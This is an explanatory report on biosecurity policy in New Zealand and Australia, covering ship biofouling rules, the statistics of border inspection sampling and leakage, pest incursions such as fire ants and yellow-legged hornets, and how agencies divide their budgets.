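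Cleaning a hull without equipment to catch the debris can introduce the species it was meant to keep out. Mussels and crabs may survive a fall to the harbour floor, some seaweeds and sea squirts regrow from fragments, and disturbed animals may release eggs and sperm. A fouled ship might leave after two days in port with nearly all its animals still attached, but a diver brushing the hull can put thousands of them into the harbour in an afternoon. Cleaning the ship where the growth began carries the least risk, because the species already live there.

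Cleaning with capture sucks the debris through a hose to a filter, and the operator disposes of the waste. Larvae and fragments smaller than the filter's pores can still escape, and cleaning can also release toxic paint. According to Riviera (2026), some ports prohibit underwater cleaning for these reasons and others allow it only under strict conditions. Dry docks avoid the problem, but most are in Asia and owners often have to book three to six months ahead.

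The four associations want ships to be free to clean their hulls without capturing the debris anywhere more than 12 nautical miles from land, where they consider the risk minimal. That is far closer than the 200 nautical miles recommended for exchanging ballast water, and larvae that drift for weeks could reach the coast from there. But the proposal is for proactive cleaning during a voyage, which removes slime, a much smaller threat than adult mussels. The case for it is good as long as crews do not also use the permission to scrape off heavy growth.

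### What owners save on fuel

Unlike ballast treatment, keeping a hull clean can pay for itself, because fouling creates drag and the ship burns more fuel to keep its speed. Canada et al. cite an estimate that, at a fuel price of $572.50 a tonne, a bulk carrier working near the equator would save a net $6.5 million over five years by proactively cleaning its hull and propeller instead of never cleaning them. The savings would be smaller for the many owners who already clean when fuel use rises.

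The fuel savings also come mostly from cleaning the large, smooth parts of the hull, so they give owners little reason to clear out a sea chest. When a ship is on a time charter, the charterer usually buys the fuel while the owner maintains the hull, so the owner may pay for cleaning without benefiting from the savings.

Canada et al. expect the IMO's rules on carbon emissions to lead to more hull cleaning. Without rules on capturing the material removed, this cleaning could spread more species.

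### National rules

The IMO issued its first guidelines on biofouling in 2011 and revised them in 2023. They are voluntary, but nearly half of the participants in BIMCO's survey had changed their practices to follow them. A few governments have set stricter rules.

| Rules | Status | What ships should do |
|---|---|---|
| IMO guidelines | Voluntary, revised in 2023 | Use suitable coatings, keep a plan and record book, inspect and clean regularly |
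| New Zealand | Binding, with document checks since 2018 | Prove continual maintenance, a recent inspection and any necessary cleaning, or a booking to haul the ship out and clean it |
| Australia | In effect since June 2022, normal enforcement since December 2023 | Follow a plan and record book, clean within 30 days before arrival, or use another approved method |
| California | Binding, phased in from October 2017 | Keep a plan and record book, and manage growth in niche areas |

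New Zealand has the strictest rules about the condition of the hull. According to MPI's *Biofouling management*, continual maintenance is enough for ships that stay up to 28 days and visit only approved ports. Ships that stay longer or go elsewhere may carry nothing but slime and gooseneck barnacles, which live on drifting objects in the open ocean and are unlikely to invade a harbour. Australia mainly asks how the owner has managed the hull. If the answers are unsatisfactory, officials assess the risk and may inspect the ship.

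*Fouling up Down Under* (2025), an article by the marine insurer Gard, reports that 86 ships failed their biofouling assessment in New Zealand in 2024. Nearly 55% of them had both inadequate documents and too much growth. Officials limited ten ships to less than 24 hours in the country. They issued 86 orders to deal with biofouling that year, down 28% from 119 in 2023. Gard does not say how many ships officials assessed, so the fall could reflect cleaner hulls or fewer checks.

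The figures for cruise ships are easier to interpret. Eleven failed in the 2022–23 season, four in 2023–24, and three out of about 45 in 2024–25. Biosecurity New Zealand's *The BorderSpace* (2026) reports that only one of 39 failed in 2025–26. Cargo ships may not have improved as much, because cruise lines have an unusually strong reason to comply when a restricted itinerary disappoints thousands of passengers.

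Strict national rules can also shift the risk of invasion to another country. Gard describes a ship from Malaysia that New Zealand rejected. The owners diverted it to Bundaberg in Australia for cleaning, and it reached New Zealand three weeks late, after the charterer had lost the business. If the cleaners in Bundaberg did not capture the debris, species from the hull could have spread in Australian waters instead.

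Some operators now avoid New Zealand because of the costs or the risk of rejection, according to Shipping Australia (2025), an industry group. In 2025 New Zealand consulted on powers to regulate biofouling between 12 and 200 nautical miles from its coast, which could stop ships from cleaning just outside its territorial waters. As of September 2025, ministers had not decided.

### Plans for a binding international treaty

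Shipowners and governments dislike different rules in different ports. In spring 2026 the IMO's environment committee agreed to draft a standalone treaty on biofouling. According to LISCR's *PPR 13 meeting summary*, some governments would have preferred to amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. That might have been quicker, because amendments to MARPOL normally take effect unless enough countries object, whereas countries have to ratify a new treaty. But most delegations thought a separate treaty had greater benefits, and BIMCO's *IMO takes a step closer to a standalone legal instrument* (2026) argues that it would make the rules clearer and more consistent.

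The IMO aims to finish the draft treaty in 2029, but governments would still have to adopt and ratify it. The Ballast Water Management Convention took more than 13 years to enter into force after its adoption. At that pace, a biofouling treaty adopted in 2029 would not apply until about 2042. The biofouling treaty may take less time because shipowners already use most of the methods, but ships will probably depend on voluntary guidelines and national rules well into the 2030s.

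Negotiators disagree about how specific the treaty should be. Norway has drafted provisions for an international certificate and a record book, and wants common tests for cleaning systems and for any damage they do to particular coatings. Canada proposes looking for gaps in the existing guidelines at each point where someone could control biofouling. In *Comments on the application of goal-based standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Shipping objects that some gaps exist because nobody has the technology to close them. For example, owners cannot keep niche areas completely free of larger animals, and few ports offer cleaning with capture. The chamber wants governments to agree on goals and check that they are achievable before drafting detailed rules.

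The failures of ballast equipment make the shipowners' warning somewhat credible, even though shipowners have an interest in lenient rules. The failures are also an argument against a treaty that relies on certificates, since the ballast systems had been approved.

The hardest question is likely to be how much growth to allow. A strict limit would send many ships to the few ports that can clean them, and BIMCO warns that this could disrupt trade. Cleaning too often also damages coatings, so growth returns faster. A loose limit would let ships keep carrying adult animals in their sea chests.

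Inspectors have to check any limit under water. The four associations want ships inspected according to risk, for example after a long idle period, instead of at fixed intervals. This would make better use of scarce divers if port officials can verify a ship's history. But the associations also expect that only a few countries will be able to inspect ships, because others lack trained inspectors, suitable equipment or water clear enough to see the hull.

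## Inspecting goods, mail and travellers at the border

Australia cleared about 19,100 vessels, 23 million travellers and 154 million consignments of cargo in 2024–25, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Biosecurity funding and expenditure report 2024‒25*. Officers can search only a small share of the goods and luggage, so they have to choose what to open and how much of it to examine. They also need a way to find out what they missed.

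### From documents to a decision

Border checks on a consignment usually begin with its documents. In Australia, software compares the importer's declaration with profiles, sets of features that officials associate with risk. According to a 2021 audit by the Australian National Audit Office, importers of goods worth over $1,000 answer questions that depend on the type of goods, such as whether they contain bark. For cheaper goods, the software searches the importer's own description for words such as "pork" or "raw".

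A false description can defeat this search. In 2026 New Zealand officers found Indian mangoes, which can carry fruit flies, in packages declared as housewares or clothing, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The Border Space* (2026).

If a profile flags the consignment, an officer checks the documents and may order an inspection. According to NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, officers following the IPPC's 2005 inspection standard, *ISPM 23*, check the consignment's documents, identity and integrity and look for pests. They often examine only a sample of the goods. Under *ISPM 23*, the officer should then be able to accept, detain or reject the consignment, or decide that it needs further analysis.

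Officials need to identify an insect found in the sample, because it may be harmless or already common in the country. Larvae of related species can look almost identical, and Haack and colleagues report that American officials identify most of the insects from random inspections only to the family level.

DNA can help identify larvae found in wood packaging. Krishnankutty, Nadel and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Tree Genera Used in the Construction of Solid Wood-Packaging Materials*, describe a project in which American ports sent live larvae from wood packaging to a laboratory. Researchers reared some to adulthood and compared a standard stretch of DNA with reference libraries. They treated sequences that differed by less than 1% as the same species, and those that differed by 2–3% as the same genus. DNA comparison also works on larvae that die before maturing, but only if a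 library holds a sequence from a close relative.

If the country regulates the pest, officials can require the importer to treat the goods, send them back or destroy them. In the United States, the decision covers the whole consignment, however few insects the officer found.

### Checking passengers and parcels

Passengers arriving in Australia or New Zealand must declare risk goods such as fruit and meat. Officers read the declaration, ask questions, and send some people to a detector dog, an X-ray machine or a bag search. Australia also uses automated profiles to pick out air travellers. New Zealand directs passengers it considers low-risk to an express lane with lighter checks.

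The best measurements of what dogs add come from Tasmania, which tries to keep out fruit flies that live on the Australian mainland. In *Border biosecurity interceptions for air passengers*, Moran, Hanea and Robinson analysed 59,917 flights from other Australian states between 2019 and 2023, adjusting for the route, the airport, and the number of passengers and bag searches. A flight met by one dog team produced an estimated 0.88 interceptions, compared with 0.50 for one human inspector. Dogs mainly increased finds of undeclared items, while more bag searches increased both these finds and voluntary declarations.

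Managers did not assign the dogs at random, so they may have sent them to flights that were riskier in ways the model did not account for. Interception counts also exclude any items the dogs failed to smell.

Parcels go through a similar process without the questions. Australia's postal service sets aside items that match a profile, and officers use dogs, X-rays or their own judgment to decide which to open. Officers do not screen letters, which the department considers a lower risk.

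In Melbourne, the department began using a 3D X-ray scanner with automated detection software in 2019. A trial produced 6.8 times as many seizures as the previous scanners. That increase cannot apply to all mail, because the department estimated that it was already catching 20% of the risk material in 2019–20, and 6.8 times 20% is 136%. Either the old scanners accounted for only part of that 20%, or the trial parcels were unusual. The trial changed the scanner and the software together, so it does not show how much the image recognition contributed.

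New Zealand installed a mail scanner using software it developed with Australia, but the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The Border Space* (2024) says staff will still have to check the images. In August 2026 the ministry was still choosing new X-ray machines for airport baggage and other items, and it expects to introduce them from mid-to-late 2027.

### How many units to examine

Suppose that a share p of the units in a large consignment is infested, and an officer picks n units at random. By the same reasoning as in the establishment formula, the chance of finding at least one infested unit, which inspectors call the confidence level, is

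confidence = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Moving the terms around gives (1 − p)^n = 1 − confidence, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

To be 95% confident of detecting an infestation of 0.5%, inspectors need to sample ln(0.05) / ln(0.995), or 598, units. They almost always round this to 600, according to *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments* (Lane, Cannon and colleagues, 2019). The same number applies to any consignment much larger than the sample.

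All of this assumes that inspectors recognise every infested unit they examine. If they notice only half, the infestation is in effect half as common, and p in the formula has to be halved too. The sample then roughly doubles:

| Share of units infested | Sample for 95% confidence if inspectors miss nothing | Sample if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
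| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If an officer examines only 600 units and misses half of the infested ones, the chance of detecting a 0.5% infestation is 78%, not 95%. The chance could be much lower for larvae deep inside wood.

A consignment can be infested even if inspectors find no pests in the sample. If 100 stems in a consignment of 100,000 cut flowers (0.1%) are infested, an inspector who examines 600 stems and detects every infested one among them will still pass the consignment 55% of the time.

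Agencies choose the confidence level to suit the goods. NAPPO guidance gives 99% as the usual level for plants for planting, and 80–95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. To detect a 0.5% infestation at those levels, inspectors need to sample 919 plants or 322 to 598 cut flowers.

Small consignments need smaller samples because each clean unit an inspector removes from a small lot makes the next one noticeably more likely to be infested. For a lot of 600 units with 1% infested, a NAPPO table gives a sample of 235 units for 95% confidence, compared with 299 under the simple formula.

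How to sample mixed consignments is more contentious. Lane and colleagues object to the advice in IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) that each lot should contain a single uniform commodity, because inspectors may then need a separate sample of 600 units for every product or grower. They show that one sample is enough if inspectors divide it in proportion to the number of units from each. For 20,000 units from one grower and 10,000 from another, inspectors would examine 400 and 200 respectively. The chance of detecting an overall infestation of 0.5% is then at least 95%, however the pests are distributed.

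When two growers' goods are inspected as one consignment, officials must reject both growers' goods if they find a pest in either's. The guaranteed chance of detection also applies only to the consignment as a whole. If 0.5% of the smaller grower's units are infested and the larger grower's are clean, inspecting 200 of the smaller grower's units gives only a 63% chance of finding an infested one.

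### Measuring what gets through

The approach rate is the share of items reaching the border that carry a pest or break a biosecurity rule. The leakage rate is the share still doing so after all the checks. If 2% of items carry a pest and the checks catch 60% of those, the other 40% get through:

2% × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8%

Of 100,000 parcels, 2,000 would arrive with a pest, officers would stop 1,200, and 800 would reach their destinations with the pest still inside.

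An agency can measure leakage by searching a random sample of people or parcels that have just finished the normal checks. In the year to June 2025, New Zealand searched 13,316 air passengers this way and found that 98.94% met the rules, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The Border Space* (2025). The leakage rate was therefore 1.06%. Two figures in the table come from *MPI reports passenger compliance up* (2021) by KVH, New Zealand's kiwifruit biosecurity organisation. The Australian traveller figures are the audit office's estimate of the approach rate multiplied by its estimate of the share that officers missed.

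| What officials sampled | Period | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand air passengers | 2012 | 4.7% |
| New Zealand air passengers | 2021 | 1.3% |
| New Zealand air passengers | 2024–25 | 1.06% |
| New Zealand mail | 2024–25 | 0.18% |
| New Zealand cruise passengers and crew | 2025–26 | 0.09% |
| Australian air travellers, undeclared high-risk goods | 2015–16 | about 1.0% |
| Australian air travellers, undeclared high-risk goods | July 2019 to March 2020 | about 2.5% |

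The rate among New Zealand's air passengers has fallen greatly over the long term, which KVH attributes mostly to a stricter regime that began in 2012. The latest drop, from 1.23% in 2023–24 to 1.06%, could easily be chance if the two surveys were of similar size. The mail figure is also uncertain, because officers found risk goods in 10 of 4,037 parcels (0.25%), but the official rate is lower, without explanation in the newsletter.

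These rates mostly measure how often rules are broken, and probably few of the goods carry a pest. The three finds in the cruise survey were two jars of honey and a salmon bagel. Leakage among air passengers was 0.29% for goods that New Zealand considers high-risk, such as fruit that can host fruit flies.

A low leakage rate may mean that the checks work well or that few people arrive with forbidden goods. Seizure figures help to show which. In the summer of 2025–26, officers in New Zealand seized declared goods from about 15,600 of 2.05 million air passengers and undeclared goods from another 3,400, according to KVH. If leakage was still 1.06%, about 21,700 people got through with forbidden goods. The approach rate would then have been about 2%, and the checks would have stopped a little under half of the people carrying such goods. Most of those stopped had declared their goods. If nearly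 all the leaked goods were undeclared, officers would have caught only about one in seven of the people who failed to declare theirs.

Australia's figures were worse. The audit office reports that officials missed an estimated 84% of air travellers carrying undeclared high-risk goods in 2015–16 and 95% in the first nine months of 2019–20. It puts the number missed in those nine months at 38,200, but that looks like a monthly average. The audit's chart of monthly estimates reaches about 40,000 in early 2020. At a leakage rate of 2.5%, it would also take only 1.5 million travellers to produce 38,200 cases, and Australia now receives more travellers than that every month.

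Most of these people got through because nobody searched them. The department estimates that officers wrongly released 16.7% of the travellers they searched who were carrying risk goods. If searches catch 83% of carriers, but only 5% of all carriers are caught, officers must have searched about 6% of them. Perfect searches would have raised the share caught only from 5% to about 6%, while searching twice as many carriers would have doubled it.

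The Australian estimates rest on weak data. A 2015 review found that officers' random samples of passengers and mail were biased and that officers sometimes fabricated or left out data. The department could not show the auditors that it had fixed these problems. In 2018–19 it carried out only 42% of its scheduled random cargo inspections. Its estimate of the rate of rule-breaking in full containers not selected for inspection rose from 1.8% in 2015–16 to 9.6% in 2019–20, but it started counting more kinds of breach in February 2019.

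In 2024–25 the department met its target for reducing breaches in high-value cargo but only partly met its target for travellers, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Audit report of the 2024–25 annual performance statements* (2025).

### Why interception counts mislead

Agencies more often publish the number of things they caught. For example, Australian officers intercepted 359,000 travellers at airports in 2025, and detector dogs found more than 40,000 high-risk items (Schmidt, in *More than 359,000 passengers intercepted by biosecurity personnel in 2025*). A rise in these numbers could be bad news, if more people brought in forbidden goods, or good news, if officers searched more bags.

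Interception counts can also include dead pests, which cannot establish a population. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries reports that interceptions of the brown marmorated stink bug, a crop pest, fell from 1,381 between September 2024 and April 2025 to 576 in the same months of 2025–26. But the number of live bugs rose from 40 to 62. Even that increase is weak evidence of greater risk, because the number of separate finds of live bugs rose only from 37 to 46.

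Targeting adds a subtler bias to inspection records. Krishnankutty and colleagues collected 516 samples of infested wood packaging from American ports between 2012 and 2018. In 82% of the cases they analysed, the packaging came with stone and ceramics, vehicles, machinery or metal. But inspectors often target heavy goods such as stone, metal and machinery because of past finds, so they would have found many infestations there even if other packaging had been infested just as often. They also do not usually record inspections that find nothing, so the records don't show whether ten infested pallets came from 100 inspections or 10,000.

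The Australian National Audit Office's *Screening international mail* notes that seizures come mostly from mail that officers screen, and that agencies then use those seizures to decide what to screen next. A route that nobody screens produces no seizures, so it can continue to look safe and remain unscreened.

Agriculture Quarantine Inspection Monitoring (AQIM), the US programme that supplied the figures on wood borers, was designed to avoid these biases. It began in 1997. Officers inspect randomly chosen passengers and shipments and record the results even when they find nothing. Each week, a seaport randomly picks two 40-foot containers for each cargo survey it takes part in. The number of inspections stays about the same from year to year even when trade grows, so a change in the number of finds is more likely to reflect a change in the cargo. AQIM measures the approach rate, while New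 Zealand's surveys measure leakage.

AQIM's sample is small. Officers inspect about 6,000 shipments with wood packaging a year, and at an infestation rate of 0.2% they find only about 12 infested ones, so it takes many years of data to detect a modest change in the rate. The programme also leaves out wood packaging with sea cargo shipped outside containers.

Interception records are biased, but they can help predict which species establish, as they did in Brockerhoff and colleagues' study of beetles. Those records covered six decades and two countries, which may have evened out some changes in where inspectors looked. The records are a much poorer guide for a single species, because inspectors can miss a species that establishes, and even weekly arrivals may not lead to establishment if the species can't survive the winter.

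### Targeted searches, random checks and rewards

Targeted searches find undeclared high-risk goods much more often than random ones. In Australia, 12% of inspections of air travellers in 2019–20 found such goods, although only about 2.6% of all travellers were carrying them. But the gap had narrowed since 2015–16, when the figures were 15.4% and 1.2%. The audit office concluded that the department might have become worse at choosing whom to inspect.

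One reason may have been that when too many travellers on a flight matched a profile, the system chose among them at random, regardless of how risky each group was. Each flight had a limit on referrals, initially 20 for high-risk flights and 5 for low-risk ones. On one Adelaide flight, officials expected 69.5% of one group and 2% of another to be carrying high-risk goods, but the system referred both groups at the same rate. Searching 20 people from the first group would yield about 14 finds, while searching 20 from the second would probably yield none.

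An agency that relied only on targeted searches could not detect such mistakes, or threats that its profiles did not cover. Random checks can reveal both, but many are needed when leakage is low. Measuring a leakage rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 searches, nearly all of which find nothing. A country with millions of passengers can manage that many, and the same survey can show whether lighter checks are safe. In New Zealand, leakage through the express lanes was 1.02%, almost the same as for all passengers.

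Some agencies also inspect businesses with a clean record less often. Australia does this for importers of certain goods. It also inspects only 60% of arrivals by commercial ships with a good history, after a study showed that past inspections predicted which ships would carry risk material. This saves effort even if nobody behaves differently, and should also give importers a reason to buy from cleaner suppliers.

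Inspecting importers with clean records much less often can weaken their incentive to keep consignments free of pests. Suppose, for illustration, that each inspection costs an importer $400 in fees and delays. A clean record reduces inspections from every consignment to one in four, which saves an average of $300 per consignment. If inspectors find a pest, the importer loses this discount for the next ten consignments, at a cost of $3,000. Since inspectors would see only one infested consignment in four, sending one costs the importer an average of $750, not counting the loss of the goods. If the reduced rate were one in 20, the discount would be larger, but sending an infested consignment would cost only about $190 on average.

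There is some evidence from New Zealand that such schemes work. Since 2023 the government has used compliance records to decide how often to audit private sites that hold and inspect imported goods. Sites that comply receive half as many audits, which lets officials visit the others twice as often. By June 2025 the share of sites that complied had risen from 79% to 92%. The ministry partly credits its extra work with poorly performing sites, so the reward of fewer audits may not have been the main cause. There was also no similar group of sites under the old system for comparison.

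New Zealand also makes some unannounced visits to these sites, including ones that have not had one recently, so operators cannot always prepare. The 2021 audit found that Australia had no policy on when to make unannounced visits to the businesses it approves to handle cargo and other biosecurity risks. In 2024–25 it missed its target for compliance among those businesses.

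## Running a national system: New Zealand and Australia

Border officers miss many of the forbidden goods that reach them, so New Zealand and Australia also act before goods leave the exporting country and after they arrive. Suppose treatment abroad kills the pests in 800 of every 1,000 infested consignments, and border officers catch half of the remaining 200. The other 100 get through, and traps, search teams and the public have to find any pests that establish from them.

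### What being an island changes

Neither country has a land border, so nearly everything people bring in passes through a seaport or an airport, where officers can check it. A beetle that establishes in a neighbouring country cannot arrive by car or by flying from tree to tree, as it can within Europe.

The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) notes that pests could still reach New Zealand in the ocean or on the wind even if all trade and travel stopped. Myrtle rust, a South American fungus that attacks trees and shrubs of the myrtle family, appeared in Australia in 2010 and on the New Zealand mainland in 2017. Scientists think wind probably carried its spores across the Tasman Sea.

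Wild birds can also carry diseases across the sea. H5 bird flu has reached New Zealand, and the biosecurity minister expects it to establish in wild birds, according to the New Zealand Government's *Poultry sector gets stronger biosecurity backing to fight bird flu* (2026). Border checks can't stop wild birds, so the government is moving its defences to farms. Under rules due by the end of 2026, anyone keeping more than 100 poultry will need a plan for keeping the virus out and for culling birds if it gets in.

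### Who runs the two systems and who pays

| | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Biosecurity Act 1993 | Biosecurity Act 2015 |
| Border agency | Ministry for Primary Industries (MPI), through its unit Biosecurity New Zealand | Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry |
| Response inside the country | MPI, with regional councils managing many established pests | States and territories, with federal money for national programmes |
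| Agreement with industry | Government Industry Agreement | Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed, and a similar agreement for animal diseases |

A separate New Zealand law, the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996, covers species that are new to the country.

Importers pay for much of the work at the border and usually pass the cost on to their customers. Australia planned to start charging ships in July 2026 for identifying pests found on them, and to introduce fixed fees in November for most identification work on cargo, according to Freight & Trade Alliance's *Changes to biosecurity and imported food cost recovery charges* (2026). These fees recover costs, but they encourage importers to buy cleaner goods only if infested goods cost more to clear.

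The Australian government also wanted farmers to pay a Biosecurity Protection Levy. The bills to impose it passed the lower house in March 2024, but the Senate dropped them in February 2025. According to the Australian Government, opposition senators had called in a dissenting report for a system that recovers the full cost of managing biosecurity risks from arriving passengers and goods. Farmers benefit greatly from border controls but have little influence over what importers bring in.

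Taxpayers fund much of the rest. In November 2026 Australia's agriculture minister, Julie Collins, said the government had committed an additional A$2 billion or more to biosecurity, including over A$296 million for the current fire ant programme. Both commitments cover several years.

In both countries, government and industry agree in advance on how to share the cost of an outbreak. Under Australia's plant pest deed, governments pay the full cost for a pest that mainly threatens nature or the public. For other pests, industry pays 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on how much of the harm falls on particular crops. Industry bodies that sign the deed also help decide whether to attempt eradication. The 25 partners in New Zealand's agreement, including MPI, share decisions and costs.

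In 2018 New Zealand set out to eradicate *Mycoplasma bovis*, a bacterium that causes disease in cattle, at an expected cost of about NZ$870 million over ten years. The government agreed to pay 68% and the dairy and beef industries 32%.

Part of that money compensates farmers for animals that officials order them to kill. Without compensation, farmers may hide an outbreak, but MPI worries that the present rules give farmers too little reason to prevent one. Scoop's *$60 Billion Industry Protected With Biosecurity Improvements* reports that a planned reform would let the government vary minimum payments through regulations or the industry agreement.

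### Australia's "appropriate level of protection"

Australia aims to reduce biosecurity risk to a very low level, but not to zero. The Biosecurity Act calls this the appropriate level of protection. The World Trade Organization lets each member choose its own level, provided it applies it consistently.

Officials rate how likely a pest is to enter with the goods, establish and spread, and how much damage it would do. A table combines the two ratings into an overall risk. If that risk is above "very low", the goods need treatment or some other condition. For example, a pest with a low likelihood and moderate consequences counts as a low risk, which is one step too high, so the conditions must reduce its likelihood to "very low". For a pest with high consequences, they must reduce the likelihood to "extremely low".

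Trading partners have successfully challenged how Australia applied this test. Canada objected to a ban on uncooked salmon, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Australia had not based the ban on the risk assessment that WTO rules require. Australia had also been inconsistent, because it admitted live ornamental fish and herring for bait, which posed at least as great a risk of disease.

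Australia had kept out New Zealand apples since 1921 for fear of a bacterial disease called fire blight. New Zealand challenged Australia's rules and won in 2010. One problem was that Australian analysts had given events that would almost certainly never happen a probability between zero and one in a million, which averages one in two million. Across 100 million apples, that average produces 50 such events, which made the trade look dangerous.

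Neither ruling rejected the very low target itself. But a target expressed in words gives officials wide discretion. Comparing their decisions on similar goods is one of the few ways to tell whether they are protecting crops or protecting growers from competition.

### Keeping out one stink bug

The brown marmorated stink bug is an Asian insect that feeds on hundreds of plant species. In the northern autumn, adults shelter for the winter in places such as cars, machinery and stacks of tiles. A ship can then carry them to the southern hemisphere in time for spring. The reversed seasons do not stop the bug from establishing there, as it has already done in Chile.

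Both countries therefore apply extra rules to goods shipped between 1 September and 30 April (Toll Group, *Brown marmorated stink bug (BMSB) seasonal measures for Australia and New Zealand*, 2026). Under Australia's rules, set out in the Department of Agriculture's *Seasonal measures for Brown marmorated stink bug (BMSB)*, vehicles, machinery, metal, wood, tiles and some other goods from 38 countries, mostly in Europe, must be treated. Lower-risk goods such as paper and chemicals face only random inspections.

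Exporters can heat the goods until the coldest surface has been at 56 °C for 30 minutes. This is easier than treating wood packaging, where the core has to reach that temperature. Exporters can also use one of three gases: methyl bromide or sulphuryl fluoride, which take at least 12 hours, or ethyl formate, which takes a little over four. Australia at first accepted ethyl formate only for treatment abroad, but has allowed it inside the country since September 2026, according to the Department of Agriculture's notice to importers, *151-2026* (2026).

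Treatment companies in the 38 countries must register with the Australian department, which can suspend them. Certificates from unapproved companies are invalid. Officials can order a sealed container to be treated again on arrival, but they send untreated open cargo away. These rules give Australia more control than it has under the international scheme for wood packaging, which exporting governments supervise. Fraud is still possible, and the department has a procedure for consignments with forged certificates.

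At the border, officers inspect every vehicle carrier that has called at a risk country during the season, and the crew must search the ship before it arrives. In February 2018 New Zealand ordered several car carriers from Japan to leave after stink bugs turned up on board.

Inside the country, officials watch for stink bugs using traps baited with the scent that attracts the bugs to one another. In 2018 New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority conditionally approved releasing a biological control agent, the samurai wasp, if the bug arrives. The wasp's larvae develop inside stink bug eggs. Testing the wasp in advance could save years, judging by how long American regulators spent reviewing the garlic mustard weevil.

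As far as anyone knows, the stink bug has not established in either country. Live bugs keep arriving, so the precautions have probably helped, but nobody can tell how much each one contributes.

### Fire ants and hornets that got through

Red imported fire ants were discovered in Brisbane in 2001, probably after living there unnoticed for years. They have since spread through much of south-east Queensland despite a long eradication programme. The current national funding ends in June 2027, according to *Eradicate fire ants* (2026) by the campaign group Sydney Knitting Nannas and Friends.

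Australia has eradicated smaller infestations, including one found at Sydney's Port Botany in 2014. But in November 2026 officials destroyed a nest at an industrial site in Auburn, in western Sydney, that may have been there for a year. Investigators then found a wider infestation, including the first colony with several queens found in New South Wales. Such colonies spread quickly and are harder to remove.

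The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026) reports that the ants probably came with an overseas import, and from a different source than a nest found in nearby Enfield in October. Two separate arrivals so close together suggest a weakness at the border, although ants from an earlier arrival could have moved within the country. The state minister demanded tighter border controls. Collins replied that federal officers had inspected nearly 350,000 commercial cargoes in the last financial year. That is about 0.2% of the 154 million consignments cleared in 2024–25, if the two figures count cargo in the same way. The number of inspections also doesn't show how many infested consignments got through.

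Two male yellow-legged hornets appeared in different suburbs of Auckland, New Zealand, in 2025 before searchers found the first queen that October, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Public urged to look out for hornets in Auckland*. The ministry's *Push to eliminate hornets intensifies* reports that genetic tests showed the hornets were closely related, which suggests a small population.

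By early November 2026, teams had destroyed 77 queens and 133 nests, and nobody had seen a yellow-legged hornet since April, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Situation update* (2026). This is encouraging, but queens hibernate over winter, and a few survivors could rebuild the population. New Zealand can declare the hornet eradicated only after two years of surveillance without a find, which probably means spring 2028 at the earliest. In case eradication fails, scientists are preparing a guide for beekeepers on living with the hornet, according to the New Zealand Government's *New research to support yellow-legged hornet response* (2026).

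A beekeepers' group praised the fieldwork in Auckland but criticised MPI for paying too little attention to other regions (Rural News Group, 2025). The criticism is reasonable, because a search concentrated around known nests will miss a queen that has travelled further in a vehicle.

The hornet response relied heavily on the public, who sent in more than 18,200 reports. Even if every queen and nest had come from a separate report, only about one report in 87 would have been right, so officials need enough staff to sort through false alarms. Detection can also depend on chance. In December 2026 an expert warned that Australian huntsman spiders had probably established near a port in Hawke's Bay, after a runner filmed one (1News' *'Tons around'* (2026)).

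### Reviews and new laws

Reviews of both systems have found that the threats are growing faster than the means to deal with them. Bland, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Allocation*, cite a forecast by Australia's agriculture department that even tripling investment by 2025 would not hold the remaining risk at its 2014–15 level. The 2021 audit described in the previous section found that the department was also missing most undeclared goods and keeping poor data.

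Australian agriculture ministers announced national reforms in April 2026 and have agreed to review the national biosecurity strategy early. By mid-September, Parliament had also passed a bill meant to make biosecurity operations more efficient, according to OPAX's *Biosecurity Amendment (Improving Operational Efficiency) Bill 2026* (2026).

New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries estimates that farm and forestry losses from pests rose from NZ$1.5 billion in 2009 to NZ$4.3 billion in 2020. It wants to increase penalties, declare emergencies faster and spend less time writing import standards. But its *Proposed amendments to the Biosecurity Act* (2024, since updated) gives late 2027 as the earliest the changes could become law. The minister has dropped a proposal to control fouling on ships' hulls beyond territorial waters.

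Some changes do not need a new law. In July 2026 the New Zealand government was running a four-month trial of a generative AI tool for the paperwork involved in import standards, with staff still making the main decisions (New Zealand Government's *New AI tool to help develop biosecurity standards* (2026)). Developing standards faster would help importers and could let officials update the rules sooner when a new pest appears.

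### Dividing a fixed budget

According to Bland and colleagues, Australia's agency has typically divided its money much as it did the year before. They recommend comparing what the next sum of money would achieve in each activity, known as its marginal benefit. Here is an invented example for an agency with $50 million to spend. The figures show the damage avoided, in millions of dollars, by each successive $10 million:

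| Layer | First $10 million | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and audits abroad | 70 | 40 | 15 |
| Border inspection | 100 | 30 | 8 |
| Surveillance and response | 60 | 50 | 20 |

The agency should fund the five options that avoid the most damage, which are those that avoid $100 million, $70 million, $60 million, $50 million and $40 million. It would spend $20 million abroad, $10 million at the border and $20 million inside the country, and avoid $320 million of damage in total.

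Border inspection has the highest average return over all three columns. An agency that ranked the layers by average return would spend $30 million on inspection and the other $20 million on surveillance, and would avoid only $248 million of damage. The last $10 million spent on inspection would avoid $8 million of damage, so it would not be worth spending even if the agency had a larger budget.

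The layers also affect one another. In the example at the start of this section, if treatment abroad cleaned 90% of infested consignments instead of 80%, officers would have 100 to find instead of 200. They would catch 50 instead of 100, so each dollar spent on inspection would achieve about half as much. An agency would have to recalculate the table whenever it changed its spending on one layer.

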